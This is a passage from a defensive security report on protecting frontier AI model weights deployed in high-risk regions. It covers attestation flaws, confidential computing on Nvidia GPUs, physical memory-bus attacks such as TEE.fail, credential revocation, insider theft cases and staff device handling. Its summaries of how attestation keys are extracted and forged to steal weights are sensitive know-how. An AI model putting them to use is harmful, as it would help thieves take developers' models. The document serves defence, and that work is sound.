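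An attacker can also deceive the key service through the connection. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden studied attested TLS, a widely used way of combining attestation with an encrypted connection. They found that an attacker can divert the connection so that a client checks a genuine server but encrypts its data for a compromised one. None of the seven methods they tested for tying the attestation to the connection prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The flaw affected real products, including the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately. It doesn't necessarily affect every key service, but a developer should have specialists check its own exchange for the flaw before sending out any weights.

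### What current accelerators provide

The SL5 Standard sets out the requirements an accelerator would have to meet to protect weights from the strongest attackers. Thiergart and colleagues want each accelerator to stay secure even when an attacker fully controls the server around it. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, meets some of these requirements.

| What the SL5 Standard requires | What Blackwell has |
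|---|---|
| An identity key that the server can't read | A key fused into the chip at the factory |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Encrypted links for up to eight GPUs |
| Memory isolation that the accelerator controls | Isolation that depends on the CPU's protected area |
| Accelerators that run only signed code | Code checks that depend on the CPU's protected area |
| Tamper protection wherever data are unencrypted | A commercial threat model that excludes physical attacks |

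The protection also depends on the CPU, which another company makes, so a developer that chose Nvidia's GPUs carefully may still lose its weights through a weakness in an Intel or AMD processor.

GPU memory is another gap. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's confidential mode controls who may read this memory but leaves its contents unencrypted. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights there as encrypted, but they measured speed and assumed the security worked. *CloakLM* is more convincing because it draws on a detailed study of Nvidia's design. Encrypting GPU memory would slow the model badly, because the GPU rereads the weights for every token it produces. The memory is harder to tap than main memory, which comes on removable modules, because it sits in the same package as the processor, but someone with the right laboratory could still read it.

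Thiergart and colleagues also warn of attacks that combine permitted operations. A compromised server might instruct the accelerator to perform several individually harmless steps that together copy out part of the weights. Current products don't prevent this. One possible defense is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator doesn't rely on the CPU and checks that tasks run in an approved order. Another is to restrict the accelerator to fixed bundles of operations that the developer has checked in advance. This needs no help from the chip maker but makes the software harder to write.

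The Vera Rubin NVL72, a single-rack system from Nvidia's newer Rubin generation, encrypts every link among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, VentureBeat reported when Nvidia announced it in January 2026. Nvidia calls it the first trusted execution environment to cover a whole rack. For models too large for eight GPUs, this removes the need to separately protect traffic between servers in the rack, but traffic between racks still needs separate protection.

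CoreWeave began offering these racks in its cloud on 1 October 2026 (Patrizio, *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*, 2026). Nvidia announced Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), it lets developers of frontier models use whole servers belonging to cloud companies or other businesses while keeping the model protected. Both products suit a developer that has to run its model in someone else's building. But encrypting more links doesn't make a chip resistant to physical attack, and a developer should get a written answer from Nvidia on whether Rubin's threat model covers a hostile owner.

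Thiergart and colleagues advise testing a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the server can't read their memory and that they reject unsigned firmware (the basic software built into a device). Security features that the chips lack take years to design, so developers have to tell chip makers what they need well before the next generation.

### How much speed it costs

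Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured how protection affects performance on a server with eight B200 GPUs and an Intel CPU. They ran each job on it twice, once with protection and once without.

| Job | Speed lost |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, with well-configured software | Under 1% |
| Running a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Running the same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
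| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Running a model on one GPU, with the software as shipped | 35–39% |

The large slowdowns come mostly from how the CPU sends instructions to the GPU. Each instruction takes about 12 microseconds longer when the link is encrypted, and a model may need well over a hundred of them to produce one token. In a simplified test with 181 instructions per token, protection made the work 2.4 times slower. With all the instructions bundled into one, the job took only 4% longer than without protection.

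Communication between GPUs is the other main source of overhead, and better software can't remove all of it. Training slows down more because the GPUs exchange so much data. Protection didn't slow the GPUs' own calculations or increase electricity use.

A site that needs the output of 1,000 unprotected GPUs has to buy about 31 more if protection reduces output by 3%, and almost 540 more if it reduces output by 35%. The larger expense could easily persuade a company to switch the protection off, so engineers do a lot for security by reducing the loss.

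Older estimates of the slowdown are higher. Jain and colleagues cite delays of 10–20% from earlier studies, at least one of which used the previous generation of GPUs. NVIDIA reports up to 98% of normal speed on Blackwell, which agrees with Asad and Grunseid's results for well-configured software.

Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long a protected server takes to start, but the transfer speeds they reported suggest that loading the weights adds little delay. Encrypted data reached each GPU at about 10 gigabytes per second. At that rate, eight GPUs could load a one-terabyte model in about 13 seconds, probably less time than the server needs to read it from disk.

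### Attacks on protected memory since 2025

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a working device for tapping a server's memory, built for under $1,000 from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Many people had thought this took an expensive laboratory, and earlier researchers had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. The attack, disclosed in October 2025, requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system, both of which a host has.

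Researchers exploited a weakness in how server CPUs encrypt memory. When the CPU writes the same data to the same memory address twice, the encrypted result is the same both times. An observer can't read the data but can recognise repeated values, and the researchers used these to work out secret keys.

Most damagingly, the researchers extracted a key that Intel processors use for attestation, from machines that were fully up to date and that Intel's own system rated as trusted. With the key, they could sign false reports on a computer with no protection. They also passed off an Nvidia GPU's report from another computer as their own, which let them run AI work that appeared protected but wasn't, without having to break Nvidia's chip. On AMD processors, they extracted signing keys from a program running in protected memory.

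They didn't steal a frontier model, but a hostile host could use such a key to do so. The host could forge a report, collect the weight key from the developer's key service and decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer. The developer's records would show a normal start. Help Net Security points out that a valid signature looks the same whether the chip made it or an attacker with the chip's stolen key did, and OPAQUE doesn't claim to have solved this.

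Battering RAM, a second physical attack from 2025, extracts secrets by making two memory addresses lead to the same place. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to the same predictable encryption. Intel once sold a version for personal computers whose encryption changed with every write, and it resisted this kind of attack. But that version could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, as Chuang and colleagues note, while the server version was designed for a terabyte, and AI models need the larger amount.

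Chip makers don't plan to fix the problem in existing processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the problem affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the newer Xeon 6, which was in the server that Asad and Grunseid tested. It repeats that the product doesn't promise to stop such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigation, for the same reason. Intel also told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption with a software update. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic as of 2026.

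AMD has made at least one exception. In December 2025 it released firmware to counter a different attack that needed physical access, even though the attack was outside its threat model, according to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. Whether AMD addresses an out-of-scope flaw seems to depend on whether new firmware can fix it.

Some recent attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, a 2026 attack on AMD's server processors that worked every time and let a malicious cloud host read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the root secret from AMD's older Milan processors. A chip derives its attestation keys from this secret. A key service should refuse machines with old firmware, and the safest policy is probably to refuse all machines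 from a processor generation whose root secrets can leak.

### When the host is the attacker

Chip makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models because they assume the data centre's operator will keep strangers away from the machines. That assumption is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company in its own country. In a high-risk region, the operator may be the attacker, or a government may order the operator to help with an attack.

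A dishonest technician at an ordinary site has perhaps a few minutes alone with a server and could go to prison if caught. A host that has decided to steal the weights can switch off the cameras, practise on identical machines and hire specialists. It can also wait for better tools. Researchers keep finding new flaws, so a chip that resists every known attack when it is installed may be vulnerable two years later.

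The usual remedies are also much less effective against a hostile host. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that machines are in a secure location, or accepting only particular CPUs known to be in one. This works against an outsider who has bought a processor and attacked it at home. But a hostile host has the approved CPUs in its own building, so the key service will accept a forged report signed with a key taken from one of them.

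The developer can still make physical attacks harder to carry out unnoticed. *TEE Anchor* notes that TEE.fail and Battering RAM both involve fitting a device to the machine. That normally means switching the server off and opening it, which clears its memory, so the server has to request the key again when it restarts. An unexplained restart is therefore a useful warning, and the key service could withhold the key until someone the developer trusts has inspected the machine.

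Inspecting servers after every unexpected restart is a burden at a large site. If 200 servers each restart unexpectedly twice a year, that means 400 inspections, or more than one a day. The developer could reduce the number by putting sensors on the doors of its locked cage and inspecting only after the doors have opened or the sensors have lost power. Where power cuts are frequent, that may still be too many inspections. A host could also tamper with a server before the developer first sees it, so the developer's own staff should receive and install the machines.

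RAND proposes purpose-built sites instead of rented buildings for the most sensitive uses. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes sites for running finished models, with restricted physical access and data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. RAND designed the sites to withstand the most capable states and believes developers can build them now with proven technology. But they have limited connections and fixed software, so RAND recommends them mainly for national security and emergency services. Few commercial customers would accept those limits. A site in a hostile country would also still be within reach of that country's army.

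Confidential computing is still worth its 1–3% overhead. It stops a curious administrator, a hacker who has taken over the host's management software, and an official with an order for the disks. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked its wider use fourth in importance among all priorities for AI security. But when choosing which model to send, a developer should assume that a determined host could eventually read the weights, however good the encryption is.

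### Secure weight modules and CloakLM

Researchers have proposed two different ways to improve on this. One is a secure weight module, which Gekker and colleagues rank eighth among their priorities. It is specialised hardware that resists tampering and protects weights from theft or misuse. Banks already protect encryption keys with sealed devices of this kind, which do the calculations internally and release only the results, never the key.

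Doing the same for a frontier model is much harder. A small chip can hold and use a key, but the model needs many powerful GPUs, which give off a lot of heat and must all read the weights very quickly. The sealed module must either contain all those GPUs or send the weights out encrypted, to be decrypted only inside other protected chips. Repairs are also difficult, since a technician who can open the module to replace a part can also attack it. A module that overcame these problems would protect the weights from the host itself, which no current product can guarantee.

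CloakLM, a software-only defense by Jain and colleagues, is meant to make theft harder, not impossible. Programs normally store a model's weights in long unbroken stretches of GPU memory, in the order of the model's layers. A thief who copies the raw memory can use this layout to reconstruct the model. CloakLM loads the layers in a random order and scatters the pieces across the memory. It also fills the link between the CPU and the GPU with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone trying to copy data over that link.

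The researchers tested CloakLM on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of memory in unbroken stretches fell from 91% to 2%. When they tried to rebuild models from copied GPU memory, they recovered up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours without CloakLM, but couldn't recover even 64 megabytes in the same time with it. The meaningless traffic increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

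CloakLM did not measurably slow answers when it rearranged the memory once every 1,500 steps. The extra traffic added about 9 seconds to the smallest model's loading time and about 36 seconds to the largest's. At the same rate, a trillion-parameter model would take about 20 minutes longer to load.

These results are promising but limited. Eight hours is a short time for an intelligence service, which could spend months on a copy and might find a better method than trying different arrangements of the pieces. Eight minutes is also too short for most security teams to notice and stop a copy in progress. In another test, CloakLM reduced a stolen model's accuracy from about 90% to 50%, no better than guessing. But that was a small model that sorts pictures into two groups, and the researchers simulated the device that would tap the link.

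| | Secure weight module | CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker it assumes | Someone who can tamper with the hardware | Someone who captures raw data but doesn't control the server's software |
| What the thief would get | Ideally nothing readable | All the weights, in scattered pieces |
| What a developer needs | New hardware | About 300 lines of code |
| Status in 2026 | A research goal | A working prototype |

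The main difficulty with using CloakLM in a high-risk region is that it assumes the server's operating system, its drivers and the software that divides it among customers can be trusted. Jain and colleagues designed it to protect against neighbouring customers, other machines on the same network and people who tap the hardware from outside. A host that controls the system software can look up where CloakLM put each piece.

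A developer could run CloakLM inside an area protected by confidential computing, which would hide from the host the record of where the pieces of the weights went. CloakLM would scramble the GPU memory that confidential computing leaves unencrypted. Jain and colleagues intended the two to complement each other, and the combination should frustrate a thief who copies only GPU memory. It would probably not stop a host that can carry out an attack like TEE.fail, because such attacks expose the CPU's memory, where the record would be.

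## Issuing and revoking credentials

Encryption doesn't protect weights from someone whose credentials permit them to read or copy the file. An administrator with a valid login can open systems that might keep an intruder out for months, and so can anyone who steals that login or forces the administrator to use it. A developer entering a high-risk region therefore has to limit what each credential gives access to there, and be able to revoke it quickly, meaning disable it before it expires.

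### What each credential opens

| Credential | What it opens | Most useful limit |
|---|---|---|
| Staff login | Whatever the person's role allows, from error logs to full control of a server | A hardware key and a narrow role |
| Service token, which lets one program use another | Storage, monitoring or the machines that run the model | One task and a short life |
| Signing key, which marks software as the developer's own | Every machine that accepts software with that mark | Storage outside the region |
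| Customer's API key, which the customer's software sends with each request | The model's answers, and sometimes the customer's saved files | Limits on spending and network address |
| Partner's administrator account | The host's management tools, and possibly whole machines | Named individuals only |

A signing key is the most dangerous credential because whoever holds it can approve altered software, which the site's machines will then run. If the same person can also edit the list of approved software, the altered version will pass the checks that come before key release. A regional site only has to verify signatures, which doesn't require the signing key, so the developer can keep that key outside the region.

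Partners' accounts are the hardest to manage because the partner issues them. If a technician leaves the partner, the developer may not hear about it for weeks. The developer can issue its own credentials to named technicians and require the partner to report departures the same day, but it still can't revoke a host's access to the tools the host uses to manage its own hardware.

### Making a stolen credential less useful

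Each region should have separate credentials. An engineer who looks after sites in Brazil and the Gulf then has two accounts, and a thief who steals the login for one can't use it in the other region. Each region also needs its own certificate authority, the service that issues the digital certificates that machines use to identify themselves. If the developer loses control of a site with 200 servers, its systems elsewhere can then reject every certificate from that region's authority at once. The drawback is that staff have more accounts, and someone has to remember to revoke them all when an employee leaves.

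Under the principle of least privilege, each person and program has only the access that their work requires. A technician who replaces disks needs physical access to the machines but no login. A support engineer needs error logs but rarely customers' prompts. Almost nobody in the region needs permission to copy weights, because a finished model arrives from abroad and stays where it is installed.

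A hardware-bound key never leaves the chip that created it, which may be in a laptop or a small security device. The chip proves its identity by signing a random challenge, so an employee has no password to type into a fake website. This protects well against remote theft, but much less against an official who makes the owner unlock the device or an intruder who takes over a laptop after its owner has logged in. Most systems also issue a session token at login to keep the user logged in, and a thief can copy that token unless the developer ties it to the device too.

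Operations on the weights should require two people's credentials. Under two-person approval, an engineer asks to copy a particular file to a particular machine, and a colleague approves that single operation with a separate hardware key. The same rule should cover raising the egress cap and changing the list of approved software. If one employee in a thousand would help a thief, the chance that two unconnected employees both would is one in a million. Two people who live under the same government are connected, because its security service can threaten both, so the second approver should live outside the region. That makes urgent repairs slower, and a tired approver may approve every request.

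Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage when nobody notices a theft. The criminals in Anthropic's misuse report needed about three hours to take over a company's cloud systems with one stolen token. A one-hour expiry would have interrupted them, unless they had first used the token to create a longer-lasting one.

Short-lived credentials make staff and machines depend on the service that renews them. If that service is abroad and the connection fails for two hours, one-hour tokens expire and the site may stop working. A developer can give 24-hour tokens to the programs that answer customers, which need few rights, and one-hour tokens to administrators, who can do more harm.

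### Revocation in order

The developer should list in advance the events that trigger revocation of credentials, because managers under pressure tend to wait for more evidence. These events include an administrator's account at a regional site reading storage that she has never used before, a lost laptop, a resignation, an employee's arrest, a missed check-in during a trip, and a change in who owns the host.

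The developer can authorise an on-duty security officer outside the region to suspend any account alone, without asking the employee's manager. A mistaken suspension is easy to reverse, so the officer can act on fairly weak evidence. Restoring access should require two people.

The officer first disables the administrator's identity, which prevents new logins. This has to include her separate regional account, any account she holds with a partner, and her door badge.

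Her existing sessions may survive, because many systems check an identity only at login. The officer therefore has to end every live connection.

Tokens and certificates can also keep working after the officer disables the account. To save time, many servers check only a token's signature and expiry date, not whether the account is still active. A token issued at 9:00 with an eight-hour life will work until 17:00, even if the officer disables the account at 9:05, unless the servers also receive a list of cancelled tokens. The officer must also look for tokens and accounts that the administrator created for programs, since these may not carry her name.

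If someone whose access is being revoked knows a password or key that other people or programs also use, the developer has to replace it everywhere. Engineers call this rotation, and they often put it off because a program that doesn't receive the new secret in time will stop working. It is therefore better to have very few shared secrets.

Finally, staff should try all the old credentials from inside and outside the site to confirm that they fail, because one forgotten system that still accepts them could defeat the revocation. Staff should also search the logs for any successful use since the suspension.

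In a high-risk region, an order to revoke a credential may have to cross a network that the host controls. The host could block the order to keep the credential working, without shutting down the site. Credentials that expire unless the developer renews them would still stop working, as long as the host can't turn back the machines' clocks. For a site with no outside connection, expiry may be the only form of revocation that works.

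### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which someone can misuse a credential:

exposure window = detection time + decision time + time until access ends

The last part is the propagation time, or how long the cancellation takes to reach every system. If systems don't check for cancellations, the propagation time is the token's remaining life.

Suppose an intruder starts copying weights at midnight. Staff notice at 8:00, managers agree to act at 11:00, and the last token expires at noon, so the intruder has a 12-hour window. If an automatic alarm instead goes off after five minutes, the officer on duty decides to act within five more, and the cancellation takes another five to spread, the window is 15 minutes. The table compares the amount of data that could leave in that time with the size of a two-terabyte model.

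| Window | Data out at 1 Gbit/s | Share of the model | Data out with a 10 Mbit/s cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 5.4 terabytes | 270% | 54 gigabytes |
| 15 minutes | About 113 gigabytes | About 6% | About 1.1 gigabytes |

At 1 Gbit/s, a thief could copy out the whole model in less than four and a half hours, so a company that revokes access the next working day would act too late. Even if the company revoked access within fifteen minutes, a thief who had already compressed the model to 144 gigabytes would have taken more than three-quarters of it. Fast revocation and an egress cap therefore work much better together than either does alone, though neither protects small secrets such as passwords.

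Unauthorized access usually goes undetected for most of the time it lasts. The contractors who reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview had access for about two weeks, including at most 90 minutes after the company found out. Revoking the key as soon as the company knew would have shortened their access by less than half a percent, so better alarms would have helped far more.

Revoking credentials automatically avoids the delay of waiting for someone to decide, but it also locks out innocent people. If 300 employees each log in five times a day and the system wrongly flags one login in a thousand, it will lock out one or two people every day. Automatic revocation might still be acceptable for the few accounts that can access model weights, but for everyone else, alerting a person is probably enough.

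### Three insider cases

The simplest failure is to dismiss someone who can still get into the systems. This evidently happened with twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter. They worked for a technology contractor that served more than 45 US federal agencies, according to *Federal Jury Convicts Sohaib Akhter in US Government Database Deletion* (Apostol, 2026). The US Department of Justice alleged that after the company dismissed them, the brothers entered its computers without authorization and blocked other people from changing databases. It alleged that Muneeb then deleted about 96 databases of government information on or about 18 February 2025.

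Some of the damage was permanent. The Record relayed a report that some agencies had lost every public records request they received between 14 and 18 February. In May 2026 a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud and of trafficking in passwords, among other charges. An employer can prevent such damage by revoking all of a person's access just before the dismissal meeting. Requiring two people to approve a database deletion would also have helped, because deletion is so quick that even a 15-minute window of access is too long.

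Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, was authorised to see most of what he took. Google restricted its trade secrets to staff whose jobs related to them, and his did, so least privilege did little to stop him. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. He had first moved their contents into new documents, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

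Google automatically limited network access for employees travelling to certain countries, including China, North Korea and Iran. It also compared where employees logged in with where their badges had opened doors, and alerted security staff if the two didn't match. But a badge reader can't confirm that the person using a badge is its owner. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* recounts that another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building on 4, 6 and 8 December 2023, while Ding was in China. Google found out only when investigators watched the camera footage at the end of the month. Requiring a hardware key or a PIN along with the badge would make this harder, unless the owner willingly hands over both.

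Google had detected some new uploads by 8 December, and an investigator questioned Ding that day. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and didn't mention the earlier files or his own company in China. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing. Google remotely locked his laptop on or about 29 December, three weeks after the interview had alerted him, and only after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive. Google didn't yet know how much he had taken, so the delay looks worse in hindsight. Even so, when a company suspects someone enough to question them about uploads, it should probably remove their access to its most sensitive files first.

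Faster revocation would not have recovered the files. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so this was after he signed the statement. By then the files were in his personal account, beyond Google's control.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the judge as saying the evidence didn't prove that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that this would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison, NDTV Profit's *Who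 Is Linwei Ding?* reported. He also has to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. A year in prison may not deter someone who expects to build a company on what he takes.

The third case is still before the courts. On 30 September 2026, an OpenAI team that searches for surveillance equipment found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company determined that the recorder had been there for about two days, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI traced it to one of its engineers, a Saudi national who was not authorized to enter the room.

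Before dismissing an employee accused of planting a bug in its office, OpenAI gradually limited his access to its systems and offices, then suspended it, put him on leave and took his equipment, as Khaleej Times reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026). The company agreed the timing of his dismissal with the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October. He had a flight to Saudi Arabia booked for 12 October, according to Constantin's *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (2026). The day before the arrest, prosecutors had asked the court to keep the case secret, arguing that he might flee if he heard about it.

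The engineer has pleaded not guilty to intercepting oral communications. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). In November prosecutors said they weren't aware of any evidence of espionage or trade secret theft. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reported that they also said one of his devices held 540 recordings, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and that his computer contained trade-secret material. An engineer may have such material for ordinary reasons. The judge released him on a $1 million bond, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

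Revoking a login does not stop a hidden microphone from picking up keys and passwords that people say aloud. In one case, someone placed a recorder in a room that had no security camera at the time, and a physical search later found it. A developer with offices in a high-risk region should therefore search its meeting rooms regularly and keep keys and passwords out of conversations there.

### When to cut a suspect off

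Cutting off access early limits the loss, but it also warns the suspect, who may destroy evidence, alert accomplices or leave the country. Revoking access in stages, as OpenAI did, is a sensible compromise if the most dangerous access is revoked first. The company hasn't published the date of each stage, so outsiders can't tell how long the engineer kept useful access.

How long a developer can wait before revoking a person's credentials depends on what the person can reach. At 1 Gbit/s, another 450 gigabytes can leave every hour. Anyone who can copy weights or release the keys to them should therefore lose that access within minutes, even if the police would prefer to wait. If the person can only read a product plan, the developer might leave the access in place for a week while investigators watch.

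Short credential lifetimes make it easier to withdraw access from someone under investigation without alerting them. If everyone's permission to handle weights expires each evening and must be justified again the next day, a refusal looks routine. This won't fool a wary person for long, but it may give investigators a few days.

The argument for waiting to revoke an employee's access is weaker in a high-risk region. OpenAI waited because the FBI was preparing an arrest. If the local security service recruited the employee, the local police will probably not arrest anyone, so the developer gains little by waiting.

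Officials may also coerce an employee into giving them access. If they detain an administrator, disabling her login gives them less reason to keep pressing her, provided they believe she can't restore it. Staff should be able to say truthfully that only colleagues abroad can restore a disabled login. Officials might still punish her for the loss of access, so the developer also needs a plan for legal help and for getting staff out.

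### Location, nationality and vetting

Google's limits on access from certain countries apply to any employee who travels there. A rule like this is easy to defend because the danger comes from the location, where officials can seize an American engineer's laptop as easily as a Chinese engineer's. The rule is harder on employees with family in those countries, who can't work normally during a long visit and may be tempted to hide where they are. A developer can reduce that temptation by lending them a laptop with limited access and not penalising them for the trip.

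Rules that restrict credentials by nationality are harder to justify unless the law requires them, because they exclude many loyal people and fail to screen out many disloyal ones. Export law does sometimes require them, as with deemed exports and the June 2026 order suspending Claude models.

Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees, 300 of them from countries that worry its security team, and that one in 500 of those 300 would steal for a foreign state, compared with one in 5,000 of the rest. These figures are invented and assume that people in the first group are ten times as likely to steal. The expected number of thieves is 0.6 among the 300 and 0.94 among the other 4,700. Barring all 300 from sensitive work would therefore leave about 60% of the risk in place, and almost everyone excluded would be innocent. Some of those excluded would leave for competitors and take their knowledge with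 them. Others might become less willing to report an approach by an intelligence service, which is one of the best warnings a company can get.

Vetting by risk matches the depth of a background check to what a person's credentials give access to. A salesperson who can see a customer list needs an ordinary check of identity and past employment. Someone who can approve operations on model weights should also answer questions about criminal convictions, debts, outside businesses and ties that others could use to pressure them. The developer should ask everyone in that role the same questions, regardless of nationality.

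Past convictions matter most when the crime relates to the job. Long before the databases disappeared, Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter were sentenced to 39 and 24 months in prison, respectively, in a case that included efforts to get secret access to State Department systems, according to the US Department of Justice. A criminal record check should find such a conviction, but it helps only if the employer completes the check before issuing accounts.

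Checks at hiring would not have caught Ding, who joined Google in 2019 and began uploading files three years later. Repeating the checks every year or two, and before any promotion to more sensitive work, gives a better chance of noticing an undeclared business like his.

Vetting local staff is less reliable in a high-risk region because the records often come from the government that the developer is worried about. An intelligence service that wants to place a candidate can supply a clean record, and it may learn from a records request whom the developer is about to hire. A developer that can't trust the results should give local staff jobs that don't require access to weights or keys. It should explain to them that this also protects them, since an official has less to gain from threatening someone who can't access anything valuable.

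## Staff devices: issuing, inspecting, wiping and reissuing

After a company revokes an employee's login, her laptop still holds its files and any spyware installed on it. Staff who travel to or work in a high-risk region therefore need devices that hold little worth stealing, and the company needs to check those devices before they reconnect to its network. Lending staff such laptops costs far less than most of the controls that protect a data centre. It protects well against copying, less well against hardware tampering, and hardly at all against leaks of what employees know.

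### How a laptop or phone leaks

Most of the risk on a laptop often comes from data the employee didn't save on purpose, such as email attachments, chat histories and temporary copies of documents she opened once. Her browser may also store passwords and session tokens. A phone can be worse, because many people use the same one to read work email and approve logins.

Disk encryption protects a laptop's contents if a thief takes it while it is switched off. It doesn't help once the user has unlocked the laptop, which border officials can order her to do. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that countries often get into people's devices at airports under the guise of a security inspection, and that capable attackers can reach devices left in hotel rooms.

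Copying a 512-gigabyte drive at 500 megabytes per second takes about 17 minutes. An encrypted copy is of little use without the password, but officials can demand the password later. A company should therefore assume that someone has copied any laptop that was out of its user's sight for half an hour.

An implant is hidden software or hardware that keeps working after the owner gets the device back. Spyware in the operating system can record what the owner types and sees on the screen. An implant in the firmware starts before the operating system, so it can survive the system's reinstallation. Implants can do more harm after the trip than during it, because the employee brings them back to an office whose systems were never in the region.

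### What NIST asks for

Control CM-2(7) in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for an organisation to issue specially configured devices to people travelling to places it considers a significant risk. The organisation then applies further controls to those devices when the travellers return.

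The organisation decides which places count as high-risk, how to configure the devices and what to do with them afterwards. As examples, NIST suggests laptops with wiped drives, few applications and stricter settings. When a device returns, it suggests checking for signs of physical tampering, then purging the drive and reimaging it, which means installing a fresh copy of the approved software. Because these are only examples, a company could nominally comply by making minor changes to a laptop before travel and briefly checking its screws afterwards.

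US government customers may ask about the procedure anyway. Cloudaware's *CM-2(7) Configure Systems and Components for High-risk Areas (M)(H)* lists the control at the moderate and high levels of FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services.

The control fits travellers better than staff who live in the region, whose laptops never come back. A developer with a local office can set its own return dates, for example by exchanging every laptop each quarter and sending the old ones abroad for inspection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly recommend replacing the hardware of the most sensitive research systems at short, fixed intervals.

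### One laptop's trip

Suppose an engineer will spend ten days in a high-risk region helping a customer install software. Her company's technicians take a laptop from a travel pool, reinstall the operating system, turn on disk encryption before adding any files, and disable the ports she won't need. They also turn off fingerprint and face recognition, which an official could use without her cooperation. Finally, they record the serial numbers, photograph the case and store a hash of the firmware so they can check for changes later.

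The laptop carries no weights, source code or old email. The engineer gets a temporary account with access to a travel mailbox, her calendar and the documents for this customer. The account can't approve other people's requests or reset passwords, and it expires the day after she returns. The company suspends her usual account while she is away, so an official who forces her to reveal that password gets a login that doesn't work. She also needs a temporary phone, because a clean laptop achieves little if she is carrying her own phone with two years of work messages on it.

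During the trip she works through a remote session. A computer at home runs her programs and opens her files, while the laptop shows its screen and sends back her keystrokes. The company can block copying, printing and downloading so that she doesn't save a file to the laptop out of habit. The session should close after a few idle minutes and require a touch of her hardware key to reopen, because anyone who grabs the laptop while it is open can see whatever she can.

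Spyware can still record the screen while she reads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five "insight security levels", ISL1 to ISL5, based on the same classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. ISL4 aims to stop standard operations by leading state groups. At that level, staff may open sensitive research remotely only from approved, fixed offices, and not while travelling, even over a secure connection. A developer worried about such attackers should limit the engineer's session to ordinary work such as email and the customer's error reports, although she will probably be less useful to her own team for those ten days.

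She should report every time the laptop leaves her control. This includes when an official takes it into another room or orders her to unlock it, when it is stolen, and when she returns to her hotel and finds it has been moved. Security staff then revoke the temporary identity and its tokens, and she stops using the laptop even if she gets it back in working order. People report promptly only if they don't expect a reprimand, so the company should tell her before she leaves that she may unlock the laptop if officials order her to, because nothing on it is worth an arrest.

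Remote wiping can fail because the command reaches the laptop only if it connects to the internet, and officials holding the laptop can keep it switched off. If they are also holding the engineer, a wipe might lead them to accuse her of destroying evidence. Storing very little on the laptop from the start is better protection.

### Examining it on return

When she returns home, she hands in the laptop, the phone, the chargers and any gifts with electronics in them before going to her desk. Technicians disable the temporary identity and keep the devices off the company's network. If the laptop is still running and they suspect an attack, they copy its memory before switching it off, because some spyware exists only in memory.

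The next step is to copy the drive before anyone wipes it. Wiping destroys the best record of what an intruder installed and when, and where the data went. That record may also help colleagues, since someone who stayed in the same hotel may have the same implant on their device. Examiners attach the drive to equipment that can read it but not write to it, copy all of it, and calculate a hash of the copy so they can later show that nobody altered it. The copy may contain customer data, so it needs encryption and a deletion date.

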